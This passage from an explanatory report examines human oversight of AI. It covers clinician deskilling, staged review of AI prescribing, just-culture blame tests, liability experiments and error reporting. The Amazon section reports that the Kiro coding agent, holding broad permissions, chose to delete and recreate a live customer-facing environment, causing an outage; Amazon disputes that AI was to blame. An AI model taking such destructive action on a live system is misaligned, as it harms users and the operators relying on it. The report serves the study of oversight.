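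The study compared different patients at different times, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period. Patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for differences they had not recorded. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by chance.

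Another result makes the fall harder to interpret. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had earlier without it, though the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. Such tools usually raise detection. Perhaps the doctors' skills had declined so much that the tool could not make up the loss, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas.

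In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Less experienced doctors did better with the AI but showed no clear gain or loss afterwards.

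Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. If so, the Polish result might reflect a habit of looking less carefully more than a loss of ability. But the Norwegian study took years, and the less experienced doctors could have improved with practice during that time, which could have hidden some loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that does not include the Norwegian trial, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

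Some industries already require practice. Gan and Gan describe American rules under which nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to stay active. Those who don't must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return. Operators also take a yearly operating test. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. A hospital could likewise have doctors work out some doses without AI, test the doctors regularly and supervise those who fall below the standard.

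Staff may need more practice at catching errors as the AI improves. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a weak AI checker caught 86.8% of errors while the checker worked and 75.0% when it first failed. An organisation with a much better checker caught 99.3% while the checker worked, but it had let its staff's practice lapse and caught only 21.5% when the checker failed. These figures depend on the model's assumptions. Retraining staff after a failure takes time, so an organisation that needs people as a backup has to keep them in practice while the AI is working.

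### Selective and staged review

Reviewing everything is expensive and makes errors seem rare, so an organisation may do better to review less work more carefully. The Swedish breast screening trial used two radiologists only for the riskiest tenth of mammograms. Suppose 1,000 prescriptions contain 20 errors, and a risk score puts 12 of the errors among the 100 riskiest prescriptions. A pharmacist who reviews those 100 will see 12 errors, compared with about two in a random 100. The other eight errors go out without review, so the pharmacist should also check some low-risk prescriptions at random to learn how many errors the score misses.

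Review can also become lighter as evidence builds. Suppose an AI prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of products applied to the skin. Physicians could check its work in three stages.

| Stage | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription before it is issued |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews decisions afterwards |
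| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

Only the first stage can stop a wrong prescription before the patient receives it. In the later stages, a physician can correct an error and find out how common such errors are, but the patient may already have used the treatment. This risk is easier to accept for a skin cream than for warfarin or insulin.

If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, they can be 95% confident that the serious error rate is below about 3%. After 500 prescriptions with no serious errors, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physicians notice every error. If they notice only 80%, the limits rise to about 3.7% and 0.75%. Seeing the AI's choice before judging it also primes physicians to agree. Asking them to choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice would show how often they agree with it independently.

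Checking a weekly sample takes little work but is slow to reveal a problem. If physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and 2% contain an error, they have a 33% chance of seeing an error each week, so they would take about three weeks on average to see the first. If the error rate jumps to 10%, the weekly chance rises to 88%. The sample has to be large enough to reveal a dangerous change before it affects many patients.

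The early results also apply only to the system that produced them. If the developer changes the model, adds stronger drugs or accepts different patients, the error rate may change. An organisation that uses this design should go back to approving every prescription in advance after any such change. Before it starts, it should decide how many errors would also make it go back.

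## Who is blamed when a person and an AI fail together

When a wrong AI draft gets past every check, the person who approved it is the easiest to blame. Their name is in the log, and the error usually looks obvious to anyone who already knows about it. The just culture approach provides tests for deciding whether the blame is fair.

### Error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness

In AHRQ PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), Marx sorted conduct into three classes. Human error is inadvertent, as when a driver exceeds the speed limit without noticing. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut the person has come to believe is safe, as when a nurse doesn't confirm a patient's identity because she already knows the patient. Recklessness is choosing to endanger others, as a drunk driver does. Under this scheme, managers support someone who made an honest error, coach someone who took a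 shortcut, and punish someone who was reckless.

Marx said nurse managers see at-risk behaviour as the biggest source of harm. It is also the hardest class to judge, because most people can come to skip a rule that everyone once followed.

The test applies to the choice, not its outcome. A surgeon who skips the safety pause before an operation has made the same choice whether or not the patient is harmed. Marx found that hospitals often judged the outcome instead, blaming the last person to touch an injured patient and ignoring the same conduct when nobody was hurt.

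In the substitution test, reviewers ask whether a comparable colleague would have done the same thing in the same circumstances. NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025) starts with this test. Managers may use the tool only if an investigation of the wider system has raised concerns about an individual. A safety specialist has to work through the tool with someone from the workforce team.

| Test | Question | If yes |
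|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Would peers with similar experience have acted the same way? | Keep looking at the system |
| Foresight | Did a workable procedure cover this action? | Go on to the next test |
| Deliberate harm | Is there any sign of recklessness, wilful neglect or intent? | Consider the professional regulator or the police |
| Health | Did illness, drink or drugs play a part? | Follow the policy on health at work |
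| Mitigation | Were there significant mitigating circumstances? | Action against the person may be wrong |

If peers would have acted differently, managers also have to ask whether the person had the same training and proper supervision. If managers find no excuse in any of the five tests, the person may face retraining, supervision or discipline. NHS England therefore allows discipline in some cases where the person was not reckless, which is stricter than Marx's scheme.

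### The clerk and the 301st payment

Suppose a clerk approves payments that an AI drafts from suppliers' invoices. The first 300 drafts are correct. On the next invoice, the AI misreads £4,800 as £48,000. The clerk approves the payment, and the supplier goes bankrupt before returning the extra £43,200.

If the clerk opened the invoice and misread it, this was an honest error. The employer should support the clerk and perhaps show the two amounts side by side. If the clerk had stopped opening invoices after the first hundred or so, this was at-risk behaviour. If the clerk had heard that morning that the AI was misreading this supplier's invoices, and approved the payment anyway to leave early, this was reckless, although the loss is the same in all three cases.

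The second version is probably the most common. Whether the clerk is at fault depends a lot on the workload. With 200 drafts in an eight-hour shift, the clerk has 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper check takes 5 minutes, the clerk can check at most 96. The clerk then can't follow a procedure that requires a full check of every invoice, so investigators applying the foresight test would return to examining the system.

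The clerk's trust also had some basis. If the AI got 1% of drafts wrong, a run of 300 correct ones would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so the error rate was probably below 1%. Suppose it was one in 300, and a check costs £2 of the clerk's time and finds 80% of errors. Checking is then worthwhile when an error would lose more than £750 (2 × 300 / 0.8). Skipping the invoice made sense for a £90 stationery order but not for a £48,000 payment. But the clerk had no way to work out that threshold. The employer could have audited the drafts, set a limit and made the software hold larger payments until somebody opened the invoice.

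To apply the substitution test, a manager might look at how often other clerks open invoices, or plant the same error in their queues. This is fairer than asking them whether they would have approved the payment, because most will say no once they know how it turned out. If 14 out of 20 clerks approve the planted error, the job is badly designed. If only 6 do, most clerks would have caught the original error, but firing the clerk who missed it still leaves a process that misses such errors 30% of the time.

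The substitution test can also excuse too much. If the queue is short but every clerk has got into the habit of not opening invoices, every clerk passes the test. The manager then has to state which invoices clerks must open, give them time to do it and enforce the rule. Marx warned that if an organisation declares a shortcut reckless and then ignores staff who take it, staff will call its bluff.

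### RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to get a sedative for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient awaiting a scan. The order used the brand name, Versed, but the computerised dispensing cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam, so a search for "VE" did not find it. Vaught used the override, which gave access to many more drugs, searched for "VE" again and clicked on the first result, according to a case summary from the University of Florida (2022). That drug was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Vaught injected it and left Murphey to be scanned. Murphey died the next day.

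Vanderbilt fired Vaught but did not report the error to regulators, though the law required it to, and told the medical examiner that the death was natural. Regulators learned of the error from an anonymous tip. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports testimony that the state health department thought the hospital carried "a heavy burden of responsibility". The department reversed an earlier decision to close Vaught's case and took away her licence, but did not penalise the hospital.

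In March 2022 a jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation, after which the court would erase the conviction.

The just-culture tests give different results for different parts of what Vaught did. Her use of the override passes the substitution test fairly easily. *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022), from ISMP, an American non-profit that studies medication errors, notes that nurses had used overrides to get almost two dozen medications for Murphey in the preceding days. Another former Vanderbilt nurse testified that cabinet delays were common at the time and that nurses could use overrides to get around them. Vanderbilt's medication safety officer replied that the hospital had fixed the technical problems weeks earlier.

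The missed warnings are harder to excuse. Versed is a liquid, while vecuronium is a powder the nurse must mix, and its cap carries a warning that it is a paralysing agent. According to KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* (2022), Vaught told the nursing board that she had been "complacent" and "distracted". ISMP notes that other hospitals had reported almost identical errors, including the same "VE" search. These reports show that other trained nurses can miss the warnings, though not how many would miss all of them.

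ISMP's strongest point is that Vaught was not reckless. Recklessness means knowingly disregarding a serious risk, and somebody who believes the vial contains a mild sedative does not see that risk. This holds even if she knowingly broke rules, as prosecutors argued. The jury acquitted her of reckless homicide, which fits this view. Negligent homicide in Tennessee requires only that the person should have seen the risk and fell far below the ordinary standard of care. Under Marx's scheme, Vaught would probably have received support and coaching, but prosecutors do not have to follow it.

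Several latent conditions made the error more likely. The cabinet let staff search for a drug by typing only two letters of its name, staff could get paralysing drugs through an ordinary override, and the radiology unit had no bar-code scanner, which Vaught had looked for. By 2020, at least one manufacturer allowed hospitals to require five letters. Many hospitals moved paralysing drugs into sealed kits.

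### The Horizon prosecutions

Unlike Vaught, who did make an error, hundreds of British sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran local post offices, were taken to court over shortfalls that may never have existed. From 1999 the Post Office required them to use Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. If Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally demanded that the sub-postmaster cover it. It also prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data, including some cases brought by other authorities.

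In 2019 High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose its problems. Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024. The public inquiry's first report, published in July 2025, found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

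Just culture's three classes do not help here because they all describe something the person did wrong. The substitution test would have been more useful. If many honest people in similar branches report money missing, the software may be at fault. But each sub-postmaster saw only one branch, and many recalled being told that nobody else had the problem. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the information that could have revealed the pattern.

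As with drug alerts, most accusations can be false even when the software is rarely wrong. If 11,000 branches each submitted accounts once a month and Horizon created a false shortfall in one set of accounts in 1,000, there would be 132 false shortfalls a year. If 50 sub-postmasters also stole money that year, 73% of the sub-postmasters with a shortfall would be innocent (132 / 182).

English courts made this harder to see by presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. To show that it was not, the sub-postmasters would have needed records held by the companies they were in dispute with. The payments clerk would be in a similar position if the employer kept a record of the approval but not the AI's draft, the model version or what the screen showed. Keeping all of these gives an accused operator a chance to show what happened.

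### "User error" at Amazon

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI coding tool had caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises what four people told the newspaper. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers used, and Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment.

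According to the Financial Times, Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally required. A senior AWS employee said there had been at least two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon disputed this in *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Amazon said a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions, had caused the problem, and that the same could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions. Storage, computing and databases kept working, and no customer contacted Amazon about it.

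Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. It called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon (*Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*).

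Afterwards, AWS added staff training and required peer review for access to production, the live systems customers use. The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* notes that Amazon did not say who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered access by an AI agent.

Amazon's account and the employees' account are more similar than they sound, because both describe a tool with too much access. In just-culture terms, the misconfigured role was a latent condition, so "user error" is a poor name for it, especially if one person set the permissions and another used Kiro. Neither "user error" nor "AI error" covers the decision to let an agent act on a live system without a second approval.

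On the substitution test, the reports suggest that other engineers worked the same way, though nobody has published figures. Amazon did at least change the system. Its statement says that it reviews incidents to learn from them, whatever their effect on customers, and does not mention discipline.

A dispute over Amazon's shopping site followed in March. Amazon said one of several recent incidents had involved AI, in which an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki. It again described this as unrelated to AI, but said its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. It also denied reports that it had introduced new approval rules for engineers using AI tools. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that an internal document had first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a run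 of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

An engineer who acts on an outdated wiki makes a mistake that many colleagues might make. Amazon said it had updated its guidance. Removing or correcting the old page would help everyone who relies on it, whether or not they use AI.

By August 2026, one of Kiro's own teams had described a more limited role for an agent that investigates faults. Somarouthu (2026) writes in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* that 96.9% of the agent's actions only read data. The agent writes up a diagnosis with its evidence, and the engineer on call decides what to do. An agent with read-only permission cannot delete a live system, even if its judgement is bad.

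### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the operator of an automated system can protect the technology and its makers in a similar way, by taking the blame for a failure the operator had limited control over. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control. Many accounts were mostly about the pilots' errors, with much less about how automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

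The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 is a more difficult case. A self-driving Uber test car hit Herzberg as she crossed the road. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. They also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and had done too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

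Vasquez's job was to watch the road, so some responsibility seems fair. The case still looks like a crumple zone because the only person who faced a criminal charge was the one given a task that people do badly. Elish's idea gives investigators a reason to compare how much blame each party receives with how much control it had, though it does not excuse every operator.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues argued in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024) that a doctor may absorb legal liability much as a heat sink absorbs heat. An AI recommends a treatment, and the doctor makes the final decision. If the treatment harms the patient, the patient can bring a familiar negligence claim against the doctor or the hospital. A claim against the software's developer is harder, because the patient may have to show how the model went wrong, and in Britain it is unclear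 whether software counts as a product under the law on defective goods.

The doctor can therefore be at fault for following bad advice and for rejecting good advice. In the NHS, the employer normally pays the damages, which protects the doctor's savings but not their licence or career. A new EU directive eases the problem for patients by treating software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and does not cover purely financial losses, such as the clerk's wrong payment.

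### Experiments on blame

In two studies summarised by Cambridge Judge Business School, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined how people react when a hospital harms a patient. In the first, participants held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to consider legal action, if AI was involved than if only a human doctor was.

The second study varied how closely the doctor was involved. The AI did the main work with limited oversight, the doctor reviewed the AI's answer, or the doctor combined the AI's advice with an independent assessment. Participants blamed the hospital significantly less, and were less likely to complain, when the doctor was involved most closely, by also making an independent assessment.

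These are reactions to described events, and real patients may behave differently. The results also concern blame for the hospital, and people who see a doctor as more involved may hold the doctor more responsible instead. A hospital could benefit from making the doctor's role more visible even if the doctor catches no more errors, which would make the doctor a moral crumple zone.

When a person and a machine both fail, people seem to blame the person more. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked participants about crashes in which a human and a car shared control. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both did, participants blamed the car less than they otherwise would have.

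In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a case where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

| Role of the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
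| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist got little or no protection from blame when the AI made the same error. Jurors blamed the radiologist much more for overruling an AI that turned out to be right. In the brain bleed case, telling jurors that half of the AI's alerts were false removed most of this added blame, but it made no clear difference in the cancer case.

Jurors see only the patient whose correct alert the radiologist ignored, not the healthy patients whose false alerts the radiologist was right to ignore. If half of the alerts are false, a radiologist who follows all of them to avoid being sued will order one needless follow-up for every real finding. Fear of liability can lead to the automation bias that the radiologist is supposed to prevent. A hospital that records how many alerts are false can at least show jurors why a careful radiologist sometimes disagrees with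 them.

A later experiment by Bernstein's group found that the order of work also affected blame. About three-quarters of mock jurors sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result, compared with about half if the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. Reading the scan first without the AI may protect a doctor in court even where it has little effect on accuracy.

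Following an AI's advice is not always legally safer than rejecting it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a case in which a doctor followed or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose and the patient was harmed. Participants judged doctors who accepted advice to give standard care more favourably than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice protected doctors less than standard legal theory suggests.

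### The case for holding individuals accountable

Some failures are choices that a better system does little to change. Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two American doctors who helped lead the patient safety movement, argued this in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2009. Wachter explained the argument in *Physician Accountability for Violation of Safety Rules* (The Health Care Blog, 2009). Most hospitals had hand-washing rates between 30% and 70%, even though some had put gel dispensers every two feet. Wachter's hospital would suspend a doctor for not signing discharge notes but would do nothing to one who never washed their hands.

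Wachter and Pronovost still accepted that most errors are innocent. They called "no blame" a tool rather than a moral imperative, and thought it was the wrong tool when doctors repeatedly ignored established safety practices. For penalties, they mostly suggested suspending doctors from treating patients, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety*. They also warned that if doctors did not discipline each other, lawmakers and regulators would step in with cruder methods.

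Hand-washing is another case where the substitution test excuses too much, since a comparable colleague might well have skipped it too.

Victims have a claim as well. KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error* reports that at Vaught's sentencing, Murphey's son said his mother would not have wanted a prison term but his father wanted the maximum. One argument for punishment is that it recognises the wrong done to the victim, while redesigning the cabinet does not. A supporter quoted in NHS England's *A just culture guide*, the predecessor of the current tool, suggests that families who ask who was responsible often want to know what happened and why. That may be true of many families, but Murphey's husband evidently wanted more. Vanderbilt's settlement gave the family money and barred them from discussing the death publicly.

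Penalties can deter only choices, so they can't stop a clerk from misreading a number, but they might make the clerk open the invoice. If skipping a check saves 5 minutes and a manager audits one approval in 20, a penalty is enough to deter skipping when the clerk considers it worse than losing 100 minutes (5 × 20). If the employer acts only after an error gets through, and errors occur once in 300 drafts, the penalty has to be worse than losing 1,500 minutes (5 × 300). People don't calculate this exactly, but small, predictable consequences for skipping a check can deter as well as a severe punishment for a rare disaster. They are also fairer, because they don't depend on whether the unchecked draft happened to contain an error.

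Deterrence can also change behaviour for the worse. After Vaught's trial, Theresa Collins, a travel nurse, told KFF Health News that she would no longer use a cabinet override for anything beyond basic saline, even if this delayed a patient's care. Punishment may discourage people from reporting errors, too.

Another reply to Wachter and Pronovost is that responsibility need not mean blame. Parker and Davies (2020), in *No Blame No Gain*, argue for holding health workers responsible if they could foresee the harm and had enough control to avoid it. Both conditions come in degrees, so a senior doctor may be more responsible than a junior one who made the same decision. Being responsible might mean apologising, explaining what happened or retraining. Blaming someone goes further, because it means treating the error as evidence of a serious flaw in their character or motives.

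The payments clerk could foresee that an unopened invoice might hide an error, but had little control because there were 200 drafts to approve in a shift. In Parker and Davies's view, the clerk might owe an honest account of what happened, while the manager who set the workload bears more of the responsibility.

Formal tests cannot settle every such case. *What is the role of individual accountability in patient safety*, a study based on observation at several healthcare sites, concludes that never holding anyone to account can make failure seem normal. But it warns that people who apply a formula for just culture can overlook how little freedom staff have and how unclear their standards sometimes are.

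It makes much more sense to penalise staff for not washing their hands than for failing to catch an AI's errors, because hand washing is simple, takes seconds and clearly protects patients. Few organisations know how well their reviewers can catch an AI's errors, or how long that takes. Until they do, they can fairly require staff to open the source document for any item above a set value, but not to catch every error.

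### Legal duties on organisations and managers

The EU's AI Act puts some of the responsibility for human oversight on organisations. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and many medical devices. Under Article 14, the provider that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret or reject the output, and stop the system.

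Under Article 26, the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, report serious incidents and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The article does not specify how much time a reviewer needs, but someone given half the time a check requires probably lacks the necessary support.

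These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, the payments clerk would probably get no protection from them, because drafting payments to suppliers is not on the high-risk list.

British financial firms are subject to a different rule, whether or not they use AI. Under the senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The regulator has to prove that failure, and a single wrong payment would not usually be enough.

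In 2023 the PRA used its powers over senior managers to fine Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. When the bank moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many could not use their accounts. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure TSB managed its main supplier properly. Such cases are uncommon, and the fines over Citigroup's $444 billion basket were imposed on the firm. But the possibility of a personal fine gives a head of payments a reason to ask how long each clerk has per draft, how many errors the clerks catch and who can stop the AI.

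Requiring human oversight can also backfire. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. The policies can then make a faulty system look safe and shift responsibility to the staff who operate it. Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and that the proposed oversight works, before using either. For the payments clerk, the employer would have to plant some wrong drafts in the queue and publish how many the clerk approved before relying on those approvals.

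## Reporting errors and changing the system

Suppose the payments clerk opens the invoice, sees that the AI has turned £4,800 into £48,000, and corrects the draft. The employer loses nothing, but the AI may misread the supplier's next invoice too, and another clerk may approve it. Preventing that takes five steps:

1. Someone notices the error or near miss.
2. They report it as well as correcting it.
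3. An investigator looks for the cause. Perhaps the supplier prints the amount as "4,800.0" and the AI ignores the decimal point.
4. The employer changes a control, for example by making the software hold any draft that doesn't match the purchase order.
5. Someone measures whether fewer wrong amounts get through.

The losses at each step compound. If staff notice 60% of errors and report 20% of those, investigators find the cause of half the reported errors, and the employer acts on half of those findings, only 3% of errors lead to a change (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5).

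The last step is easy to drop once the investigation ends. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), written for hospital risk managers, recommends making sure each action has an owner who knows about it. The team should meet within 60 days of the final investigation meeting to check progress, then audit the change until it has lasted 12 to 18 months. A developer may update an AI model several times in that period, so the employer should also repeat the measurement after each update.

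### How aviation protects people who report

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine American pilots or suspend their licences, so they have good reason not to tell it about their errors. In 1975 the FAA started a voluntary reporting programme and arranged for NASA, which does not enforce aviation rules, to receive the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works.

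Anyone who uses or works in the aviation system can send NASA a report, with their name and contact details on a separate strip. NASA staff can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the time and return it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. They also delete anything else that might identify the people in the report. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they remove the identifying details and promptly alert the FAA. According to NASA, the staff are retired controllers and mechanics, and active and retired pilots.

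The FAA promises not to ask for these reports or use them to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence as long as:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years
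- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip proves that a pilot filed a report. A pilot who accidentally strays from the assigned altitude and reports it the next day would normally keep their licence, but could lose it if they strayed deliberately. If the error caused an accident, NASA would forward the report, with the pilot's name, to the FAA and the accident investigators.

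The same slip can therefore lose its protection because of its outcome, which is in tension with just culture. The practical justification is that investigators will hear about an accident anyway, but they may not hear about a near miss unless someone reports it.

The FAA says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. That is a good reason to trust the system, though we can't tell from it how many pilots still keep quiet. The waiver covers only the FAA's penalties, so an airline could discipline the pilot. A bank or hospital could copy the design by having an outside body receive reports, but removing names works less well in a small team. If only one clerk handles a supplier's invoices, colleagues will know who wrote the report.

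### Fear and the number of reports

Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises a 1996 study of eight hospital units by Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard. Detected drug error rates were higher in units where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. Edmondson had expected units with better leadership to have fewer errors.

Edmondson's explanation was that staff in those units were more willing to report errors. The units differed widely in how managers treated mistakes, according to Harvard Magazine. In one punitive unit, a nurse who had made an error felt treated like a naughty toddler. Managers of the more open units told staff about their own mistakes.

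The number of reports depends on two things:

Reports = errors × share of errors reported.

Suppose one ward makes 100 errors and reports 20% of them, while another makes 60 and reports half. The second ward is safer but looks worse, because it has 30 reports and the first has 20.

This is a plausible reading of Edmondson's result, but the study covered only eight units, and nobody knew how many errors each one had actually made. The better-rated units might also have had sicker patients or more drugs to give. A stronger test would reduce penalties in randomly chosen units and count errors independently in all of them. The study supports the idea that fear lowers reporting, but it cannot show by how much.

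A manager needs a separate count of errors to tell whether a rise in reports is good or bad. Suppose monthly reports of wrong payments rise from 12 to 30. If random audits suggest there were about 60 errors in each month, staff have gone from reporting 20% of errors to reporting 50%, which is good news. If the audits suggest that errors rose from 60 to 150, staff are still reporting 20% and the process has got much worse. A fall is just as ambiguous, as with Citigroup's drop from 13 large near misses to 10. Setting staff a target of fewer reports is a bad idea, because the easiest way to meet it is to leave errors unreported.

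### Stronger and weaker fixes

Once investigators know the cause, they have to choose a remedy. Many hospitals rank the options with a scale that the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed. Changes that work without anyone having to remember them rank highest. These include forcing functions, which make the wrong action impossible or the right one unavoidable. Examples are a hard stop and a feeding-tube connector that doesn't fit an intravenous line.

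For the misread invoice, the options might be:

| Strength | Possible action |
|---|---|
| Stronger | Software holds any draft that differs from the purchase order |
| Intermediate | The screen shows the invoice beside the draft amount |
| Weaker | A manager reminds clerks to check, retrains them or adds a second signature |

In an example from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a hospital sends a patient home without telling her doctor about her chest X-ray result, and she returns a year later with advanced lung cancer. Updating the policy on test results would be a weaker action, and giving every X-ray patient standard written follow-up instructions would be an intermediate one. The stronger action, according to IHI's *Action Hierarchy Tool*, is to send flagged results to the doctor automatically and require the doctor to acknowledge them.

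In *Guidelines for Development of Strong Corrective Actions*, the Joint Commission, the main American hospital accreditor, calls for at least one stronger or intermediate action for each root cause. It says training and new policies are often necessary but unlikely to produce a lasting improvement alone.

IHI classes double checks and warnings as weaker actions too, which fits the disappointing results of nurses' double checks in Sydney. But the scale ranks actions by how much they rely on people, not by trial results. Making clinicians type a patient's initials relies on their attention, but it cut wrong-patient orders by 40% on the trial's measure. Penn Medicine's block on warfarin orders was a stronger action, but it delayed treatment for four patients. Investigators should use the scale to find better options and then test the one they choose.

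In practice, hospitals mostly choose from the lower part of the scale. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, examined 300 Australian investigations of the most serious incidents from 2022 and 2023. They rated 43% of the recommendations weak and 51% medium, which leaves about 6% strong. Of the contributing factors investigators identified, 47% concerned people, a category that includes the patient's condition and communication within the team as well as staff error. Investigators identified no contributing factors in 23% of the investigations.

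National investigators did no better on this measure. *From safety science to operational reality* (Peerally, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 reports by England's national patient safety investigators. Of their 39 recommendations, 36 were weak, three were intermediate and none was strong. Interviews suggested several reasons why hospitals often don't turn a recommended policy into something stronger, though a national body might reasonably expect them to.

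The investigators could not enforce their recommendations, and admitted softening those that the receiving organisations called unachievable. The recipients wanted a business case that gave the size of the problem and the cost of fixing it. They also received so many recommendations from different bodies that one recipient described "drowning in it". Reports rarely named a person responsible for acting. Peerally and colleagues interviewed only 11 recipients, but a local investigator can learn from their complaints by giving each recommendation a cost, an owner and a deadline.

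Even a good investigation may not prevent the next error. Bowditch and colleagues found little evidence that incident investigations in healthcare reduce harm. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of hospital investigations, found no agreement on how to judge whether recommendations work. Investigations may still help, but hospitals can't know unless they measure the results.

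### Blameless reviews in software

Many software companies investigate failures with a "blameless postmortem". The engineers involved write down what they saw, what they did and what they expected to happen. The group then looks for the conditions that made the error likely, assigns each fix to someone and shares the write-up. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, described the practice in 2012, and a 2016 book by Google engineers made it more widely known.

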